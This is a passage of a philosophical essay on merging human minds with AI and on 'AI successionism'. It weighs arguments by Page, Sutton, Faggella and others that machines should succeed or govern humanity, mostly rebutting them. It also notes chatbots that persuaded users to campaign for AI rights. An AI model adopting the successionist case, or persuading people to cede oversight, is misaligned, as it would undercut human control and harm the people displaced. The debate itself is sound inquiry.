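Split-brain patients offer uncertain support for the idea. Parfit describes a simplified test in which a patient looks at the centre of a screen that is red on one side and blue on the other. Asked to name the only colour he can see, he writes "red" with one hand and "blue" with the other. Parfit concludes that the patient has two streams of consciousness but is not two people. Others think two people share the body. The actual evidence is also less clear-cut than this test. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate with either hand where an object had appeared anywhere in view, but couldn't compare objects on opposite sides.

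These patients make it plausible that the unity of a mind depends on physical connections. They don't show that new connections would unite two minds, because the halves of one brain, unlike the brains of two adults, developed together, have shared a body all their lives and remain linked at deeper levels after the operation.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins born in Canada in 2006, have a bridge of tissue between their brains. Their family and doctors have reported that each can sense some of what the other sees or feels, but the sisters have different tastes and personalities. If the reports are accurate, two people can share some experiences and remain two people. But the twins' brains have been joined since before birth, and researchers have published few controlled tests of what they share. So we can't infer from their case what a much larger bridge would do, or what would happen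 to adults who had first lived apart. Madden's *Personal Identity and the Self* discusses conjoined twins and split brains as difficulties for the view that each person is a human organism.

None of this evidence involves AI. Sotala and Valpola expect an exocortex to join a mind only if it handles competing signals by the same rules as the cortex. An AI built on other principles might remain a separate system even if it exchanged huge amounts of information with a brain. People who become nodes in the global brain that Schneider expects could also keep their own brains and streams of thought. They would be fairly safe from ceasing to exist, but joining could still threaten their values and their power to act on them.

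### What becomes of two people's values

In *Personal Identity*, Parfit imagines fusing with someone else. He likes the architect Palladio and intends to visit Venice, while the other person likes the painter Giotto and intends to visit Padua. The fused person can have both tastes and make both trips. But Parfit always votes Labour and the other always votes Conservative, so the fused person will be a floating voter. Parfit denies that fusion is clearly death, and remarks that "only the very self-satisfied" would think so, since many people welcome treatments that change their desires.

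The example is optimistic partly because the two people count equally. If a thousand people merged on equal terms, the values they all shared would survive, but a value that only one of them held would have about a thousandth of the weight. A person who joined a much larger AI might count for even less. People might also misjudge how much they agree. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that merge to promote communism, study it more deeply, and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist.

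Values can fade even if nobody else's compete with them. Suppose a person has 100 upgrades, and each keeps 99% of what they still care about. The share left at the end is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

This example assumes that a person's values can be added up, that every upgrade removes the same fraction of what remains, and that nothing restores lost values. It also leaves out any new values. The table shows how much the result depends on restoring lost values.

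| Share of each loss that the person recovers | Left after 10 upgrades | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| Half | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| Nine-tenths | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If each upgrade changes a person by 1%, someone who compares themselves only with their previous version will never see a larger change. To notice the total change, they would need a record from before the first upgrade, or old friends willing to tell them how they had changed. To reverse it, they would also have to want the lost values back, and a person who has stopped caring about music has little reason to start again. They could arrange beforehand for some changes to be reversed automatically, but then an earlier, less experienced self would be overruling a later one.

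Which values are lost also matters. Losing 63% of them would be trivial if they were all preferences about food and wallpaper, but a disaster if they included love for one's children. The losses might not be random either, because a company that sold the upgrades would have a reason to weaken any value that made its customers likely to leave.

Transhumanists can argue that people's values change even without joining a larger mind. If ordinary life replaced 1% of a person's values each year, a 70-year-old would have kept about 61% of those they had at 20, and many 70-year-olds are glad their values changed. People become parents, give up gambling or lose a prejudice, and later regard this as growth. The percentage measures only how much a person's values have changed, and the change might be an improvement.

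This is a good reply to anyone who wants people to stay exactly as they are. But a person's later approval can't be the only test, because successful brainwashing produces approval too. Stronger evidence of growth is that the earlier person would have agreed to the change after hearing the reasons for it, and that the later person can still examine and reverse it. Speed also matters, because with monthly upgrades the 100 changes would take little more than eight years, which leaves much less time for second thoughts than half a century does.

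### Consent, exit and refusal

A person can't give informed consent to a merger if nobody can tell them whether they will survive it. They could still accept the risk, as people do with dangerous surgery, if they knew about the uncertainty and had an acceptable alternative. A full merger would also share secrets their friends had told them with people those friends never chose to trust. The law would have to decide whether the merged person owes each member's debts and whether forcing someone to merge is murder, questions that Sotala and Valpola raise but don't answer.

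Leaving a merged mind could be harder than joining it. Sotala and Valpola don't know whether minds could separate without serious damage after a long merger. If two people had become one stream of thought, neither could separately ask to leave. To address this, the link could disconnect at fixed times and resume only if both people, once apart, agreed. This safeguard would fail if the merger had made them unable to live apart.

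People can realistically refuse to join only if they can live decently without joining, and Turchin and Joslyn expected those who stayed out, whom they called "human plankton", to be unable to compete. If so, people might each freely choose to join and together bring about a result that most of them don't want.

Suppose everyone earns 100, and most people would give up 15 of it to stay unmerged. At first, people who merge earn 110, so only the few who would give up less than 10 to stay unmerged do so. They then take work from everyone else, whose pay falls to 80. As merged people compete with one another, their pay drifts back to 100. For most outsiders, staying out is now worth 80 + 15 = 95 and joining is worth 100, so they join. Nobody forced them, but each has gone from the equivalent of 115 to 100.

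In this example, paying each outsider slightly more than 5 would keep most of them out. If merging made members far richer, they could easily afford this. But outsiders would have to secure the payments while members still needed their work or votes. The money also wouldn't give outsiders a say in what the larger mind did to their world.

### How a larger self could have more freedom

Joining might also increase a person's power to act on what they value. The two halves of a healthy brain can do far more together than either could alone. Neither half can act independently, but hardly anyone considers them oppressed, and the person's freedom belongs to the whole. A merged mind might be free in the same sense.

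A merged mind could do things that its members couldn't do alone. Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist and a physicist who merge and notice a connection between their fields. Separately, neither would have known which question to ask the other. Merged minds could also trust each other completely, because none could hide an intention to cheat. And if unmerged people are going to lose influence anyway, staying out doesn't protect their agency. Someone who cares above all about curing a disease might achieve more as a small part of a mind that shares this aim than as a free individual without influence.

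Turner and Schneider discuss a milder example, an Alzheimer's patient who relies on a device to remember. If the device counts as part of her own mind, she isn't relying on anything outside herself, and it has made her more autonomous, even though her need for it looks like a loss of independence. This seems right as long as the device serves her purposes and nobody else can change the information it gives her. Shi similarly argues that users should be able to accept, reject, reinterpret or delete what a machine adds to their thinking.

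The comparison with the halves of a brain works less well as the merged mind grows. The two halves share one body and one life, so they rarely have reason to want different things. Among a million members, a person with common aims might gain a great deal of power, but a person with unusual aims would almost always be overruled. Citizens of a large country also have very little influence over its government, but those who lose an election can still live much as before, while a member of a fully merged mind has no separate life to return to. So people seem most likely to gain agency by joining a few others who share their aims, through links that leave part of each mind private.

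Parfit suggested that people could choose a partner for fusion as carefully as they choose a husband or wife, perhaps after a "trial fusion". They could begin with a link that shared only what each saw, switch it off after an hour, and check separately whether each wanted the same things as before.

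## Whether the direction of evolution is a reason to follow it

Some researchers and transhumanists think people ought to let intelligence evolve beyond them, even if most people would rather it didn't. They doubt that humanity has a right to refuse to be surpassed, as two people who link their minds for an hour have a right to refuse a longer merger. Some of them would accept human extinction as part of that evolution.

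### The case for making way

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec gave this view its most appealing image by presenting future machines as our children. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him saying that he was less alarmed than many people because he considered these machines "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form". Parents usually hope their children will outdo them, and don't feel defeated when it happens.

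In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) recalls a party at which Google's co-founder Larry Page argued late into the night with Elon Musk. Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He thought life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused Musk of being "specieist", meaning he treated some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon.

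Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by rewarding success), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that four things make succession inevitable.

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

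These steps are all predictions, and Sutton accepts that succession could go well or badly. He welcomes it because, from "the point of view of the universe", it begins a fourth great stage, after stars, planets and life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but designers can understand and change the minds they build. In his talk *The future of AI* (2026), he recommends meeting this stage with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

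The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor", which a *Wired* report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society describes as an intelligence so wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a speech he gave in New York to an audience that included staff of leading AI companies. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it, and asked why people should object if AI could carry it much further.

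In his October 2025 Mindplex essay, Prisco says he is among those who see giving birth to superintelligent "mind children" as "our cosmic destiny and duty". He hopes flesh-and-blood humans will remain relevant, but says his philosophy would oblige him to oppose a ban on superintelligence even without his practical objections.

Musk's view is less clear. In an October 2026 post about humanity as a "biological bootloader", he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for such a bootloader. He did not write that people have a duty to do it. Many people nevertheless took the post to mean that machines should replace humans, and Torres quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus calling it terrifying. According to 江流川, Musk said in an interview broadcast two weeks later that AI might still threaten humanity's existence.

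These writers rely on three arguments, often without separating them. One is that evolution is heading towards greater minds and people should go along with it. Another is that more intelligence is better in itself. The last is that preferring humans is a prejudice, like racism.

### From what happens to what should

Predicting where evolution is heading doesn't make the outcome good or bad, as Musk's own posts show. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* reprints one from 2014, in which he hoped that humans were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence and added that this was "unfortunately" increasingly probable. By 2026 his forecast had hardly changed, but he was calling the outcome a success.

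David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality would describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how they ought to be. A conclusion about what people ought to do needs at least one premise about what is good or right. Some philosophers have looked for exceptions. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay. But that example depends on a promise, and humanity has not promised to follow the direction of evolution.

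The premise that people should help along whatever the universe is tending towards would fill the gap. But most physicists expect the stars to burn out eventually, so the premise would imply that people should help this happen, which nobody believes. Effective accelerationists appeal to the tendency of matter to capture energy and disperse it, but a forest fire does that too. To explain why people should assist the growth of intelligence and not the fire, they have to say what is good about intelligence, which makes its place in cosmic history irrelevant to the argument.

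In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley criticized an earlier version of this argument. Some of his contemporaries thought that the struggle for existence would perfect society because it had produced humans. Huxley replied that evolution had produced cruelty as well as kindness, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Like Bostrom with his plague example, he also argued that the fittest are not necessarily the best, since the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae if the northern hemisphere cooled again. He concluded that society makes moral progress by combating the "cosmic process" of evolution rather than imitating it.

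In an introduction he added the next year, Huxley compared civilisation to a garden. Weeds would take over if the gardener stopped work, but nobody regards this as a reason to stop. He may have made nature sound too brutal, since cooperation also evolved. But his main point still holds, because having evolved doesn't make cooperation good. If "natural" doesn't mean "right", then some of Page's opponents also can't show that replacing humans is wrong by calling it unnatural.

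Where things are heading still matters for practical decisions. If Sutton's four steps are correct, people should prepare for succession, just as people on a flood plain should prepare for floods, but they don't have to celebrate it. Sutton says that people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. If he is right, the direction of evolution doesn't determine which view they should take.

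### The missing ladder

The argument also depends on evolution having a direction, and many biologists doubt that it has one in the required sense. The most complex living things today are far more complex than those of three billion years ago. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that this could happen without any tendency to progress, because life began about as simple as it could be and had little room to become simpler.

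A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a thousand lineages start at the minimum level of complexity. In each period, each lineage moves one step up or down with equal probability, except that a lineage at the minimum can only move up. After 100 periods, their average height is about

√(2 × 100/π) ≈ 8 steps,

and the highest is probably more than 30 steps up. An observer in that lineage might look back on its ancestors and see a steady climb. But nearly three-quarters of the lineages are still within ten steps of the bottom, and none of them was ever more likely to rise than to fall, except at the minimum itself.

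Real evolution is less random than this. Predators and prey can push each other towards better senses and bigger brains, though biologists disagree about how much of the overall trend such pressures explain. Selection pressures have also led many lineages to lose complex organs. The ancestors of tapeworms had guts, and the ancestors of blind cave fish had working eyes. Bacteria have stayed small and simple, and they are still among the most successful organisms on Earth.

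Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, points out that every species alive today has an unbroken record of successful reproduction going back billions of years, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. He pictures evolution as a disc spreading outward, with all living species on its rim. He thinks intelligence can't be ranked on a single ladder either, because it consists of many abilities that vary separately. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but it is bad at most of what people do well.

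A system that did better than people at every kind of thinking would be smarter than humans however anyone weighted the different kinds, so Kelly goes too far in concluding that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. AI has come much closer to being such a system since he wrote. But his argument does make it hard to see succession as the next step up in evolution. Natural selection has no goals, so neither humans nor superintelligence can be its goal.

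### What intelligence is worth

Perhaps people should create greater minds because such minds are valuable, regardless of evolution's direction. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes Faggella describing a worthy successor as having more capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value" than all of humanity. The word "subsequently" implies that moral value follows from ability, which is a large step that needs justification.

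Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. By that definition, intelligence is about as good as the goals it serves, since it can help a doctor save more patients or a poisoner kill more people. Intelligence may also have some value in itself, as people who love mathematics or chess tend to feel, but hardly anyone thinks this makes up for the deaths of the poisoner's victims. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, writes that he used to accept the case for succession. He now calls the step from "superior" to "therefore must take over the cosmos" a "non sequitur from hell", though he still expects machines to surpass people at almost everything.

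Scott Alexander compares two futures in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy. They argue about politics, make art that humans couldn't understand, and remember their human ancestors fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. That machine might be at least as intelligent as the minds in the first future.

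How good these futures would be depends in large part on whether the machines are conscious. If they aren't, and nobody else is left to experience anything, it is hard to see who benefits from a galaxy full of machinery. Alexander hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete humans would also be conscious, but admits that consciousness might come with only a few ways of processing information. Page told Tegmark that whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. Faggella can't dismiss the question, because his argument about the torch depends on AI carrying the flame. The astronomer Martin Rees's interview on the podcast The Trajectory makes the condition explicit in its title, *If they're conscious, we should step aside*.

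Alexander would also want successors to be distinct individuals and to keep some curiosity and art. He thinks these are far from guaranteed. Music, for example, may be a by-product of how human brains work, and a system built only for one purpose might have no use for it. His wish for distinct individuals also counts against a planetary superorganism that had become a single mind, even a highly intelligent one.

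Nobody yet knows how to check whether a machine is conscious, and people who take the cosmic view should be especially willing to wait until someone does. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that the expansion of the universe puts roughly one part in five billion of what humanity could ever reach out of range each year. Waiting a century would therefore cost about

100 / 5,000,000,000 = 1/50,000,000

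of the total. If the wait raised the chance of a conscious and decent successor by even one in a million, it would be worth that cost.

The greater risk of waiting is that people might destroy themselves in the meantime. If that risk were 0.1% a year, the chance of disaster within a century would be about 10%, and the research done in that time would have to improve the odds by much more than that to justify waiting. Even then, a sensible decision would depend on comparing these risks, a step missing from Prisco's "full speed ahead, and the universe will provide".

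### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

Page's accusation comes from animal ethics. Peter Singer popularized the word "speciesism" in *Animal Liberation* (1975), arguing that equal suffering matters equally, so ignoring a pig's pain because of its species is as arbitrary as ignoring a person's because of their race. The same reasoning would protect an AI that could suffer, even though it is made of silicon. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes successionism as false and dangerous, but also says it is unsound to flatly deny that AI could ever matter morally.

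But Singer's principle is one of equal consideration, which isn't enough to support Page's conclusion. People who oppose racism don't infer that one race should make way for another. Ranking beings and expecting the lower ones to make room looks more like racism than opposition to it. Faggella has described a successor as above man "as man is above rodents", which should worry anyone who thinks people treat rodents badly.

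Alexander tests the accusation by imagining a fleet of aliens who intend to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and their technology is far ahead of ours. He asks whether people should defeat them if some clever trick made it possible, and bets that even Page would say yes. He also asks whether a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out their people would have been racist, which would be a very strange use of the word.

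He argues that everyone has rights to life, liberty and property, and that being more advanced doesn't entitle anyone to violate them. This defence of humanity doesn't favour humans, because the same rights would protect peaceful aliens from them. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that didn't use force. So his argument doesn't apply to a gentler succession, in which people have fewer children each generation and leave everything to machines they admire.

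Objecting to the gentle version requires some kind of partiality, a special concern for one's own. Parents who save their own child from a fire before a stranger's aren't prejudiced, and most people would think less of them if they tossed a coin to decide. Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty to humanity in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without humans. He thought a human who agreed to help them because their reasoning was impartial would have missed the question of whose side to be on.

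Partiality needs limits, since racists also claim to be looking after their own. Parents may pay for their own child's piano lessons when the money could have fed a stranger, but they may not steal the stranger's food to pay for them. Similarly, people might be entitled to keep humanity going without being entitled to torture AIs for convenience. Race is also a bad basis for loyalty partly because racists have usually relied on false beliefs about the people they exclude. Someone can want human life to continue without holding false beliefs about AI, and could even agree that an AI was cleverer and kinder than any human.

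Vox's article argues that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is a good reply to people who claim to speak for the cosmos, but it doesn't settle how to weigh people against conscious AIs, whose lives would be valuable to them too.

### Successors who are better than people

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that if AIs turn out to be conscious, kind and much wiser than people, we should let them make most of the important decisions. Nearly every past society did terrible things that it thought were normal, such as keeping slaves or torturing prisoners, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. Evolution made people only moderately virtuous, whereas developers could try to make AI as virtuous as possible. The blogger guesses that a future without this handover would have less than 1% of the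 value of the best future.

That guess depends heavily on a disputed way of measuring value. It assumes that most of what matters will happen to enormous numbers of digital minds in space, and that a future can be nearly worthless because it has far fewer happy minds than it could have. The blogger also notes that, under two leading theories of population ethics, one theory's ideal world could be actively bad by the other's standards. An AI that confidently acted on the wrong theory might therefore do more damage than muddled humans would.

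People would also have to recognise moral wisdom greater than their own. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking philosophers to judge the AI's work, and first trusting the AI with smaller decisions, such as running a company. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* warns that people may confuse progress in moral philosophy with progress in persuasion. Some chatbots have already convinced users to campaign for AI rights, though few people would want those chatbots to govern. If an AI changed the philosophers' minds, they might not be able to tell whether it was right or just very good at arguing.

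This proposal is much milder than replacement. Humans could keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AIs decided what to do with the distant stars. Many people might accept this bargain, since few have plans that involve other galaxies. But they would have to trust the AIs to honor it after people could no longer enforce it.

Bentham's Bulldog and Sutton also point out that every generation gives way to one it doesn't control. Ancient Egyptians would have been appalled by modern values, and most people are glad that the Egyptians couldn't make their own permanent. The same reasoning suggests that today's humans shouldn't make theirs permanent either.

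Handing power to AI differs from handing it to our children partly because human generations overlap. Less than 1% of people die in a typical year, and newborns take decades to reach positions of power, while their elders teach them, argue with them and learn from them. AI could take over much faster, and it might not share the needs and feelings that make even ancient Egyptian love poems easy to understand. Patel points out to Sutton that kinship isn't enough. People would hesitate to hand power to the next generation if they expected it to be Nazis, even though Nazis were human. He would rather do what good parents do and give AI sound values without planning its whole life.

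The comparison with children also fails to support a duty to step aside. The old lose their place mostly because they age and die, and nobody thinks they should die sooner to make room. Parents owe much to the children they have, but couples who decide not to have any don't wrong the children they might have had. Similarly, moral concern for existing AIs doesn't imply that people must create more. Sutton adds that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". If he means this, succession would need the consent of the people it replaced, who could refuse.

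### What people would owe to conscious AI

Each claim in the table requires an assumption that the one above it doesn't, so a person can believe that AI minds matter as much as human ones and still reject any duty to give them control of the world.

| Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| People should not make AIs suffer without a very good reason | AIs can suffer |
| AIs should have some legal rights | They also have lasting interests that the law can protect |
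| AIs should make the most important decisions | They also decide better, and having a say matters much less than deciding well |
| People should create as many happy AIs as possible, at almost any cost to themselves | Beings who don't exist yet have a claim to be created |
| People should accept extinction if AIs would use the world better | Large enough benefits to some justify taking everything from others |

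Singer's argument supports the first row and perhaps the second. The view that a larger total of happiness is always better may support all five rows. But it would also require people to make way for any species that was happier and more numerous, and many philosophers see this as a reason to doubt it.

Giving each human extra moral weight would not be enough to outweigh such totals. Bentham's Bulldog cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans. Even if each human counted a thousand times as much as each digital mind, the digital minds would outweigh humanity a trillion to one. Rights, by contrast, limit what anyone may do to a person, however many others would benefit. For example, most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient for organs, even to save five others.

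Sutton's stronger objection to keeping AI under human control is that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports. He is probably right if those systems are conscious and want to be free, but that is as much a reason not to build them as a reason to give them power. Developers could try to make useful tools that don't feel anything, though they won't know whether they have succeeded until someone can test for consciousness.

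The hardest case would be a world that already contained billions of conscious AIs. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving them political rights, which would eventually let them make nearly all decisions because they would be so numerous. With equal votes, AIs might then succeed humans through elections. But a company that could copy one loyal AI nine billion times would control more votes than all the humans on Earth, which few people would call fair. Countries already protect smaller groups from larger ones with constitutions, federal systems and separate chambers of parliament. People and AIs could agree on similar protections, but people would be much better able to insist on them before making the copies.
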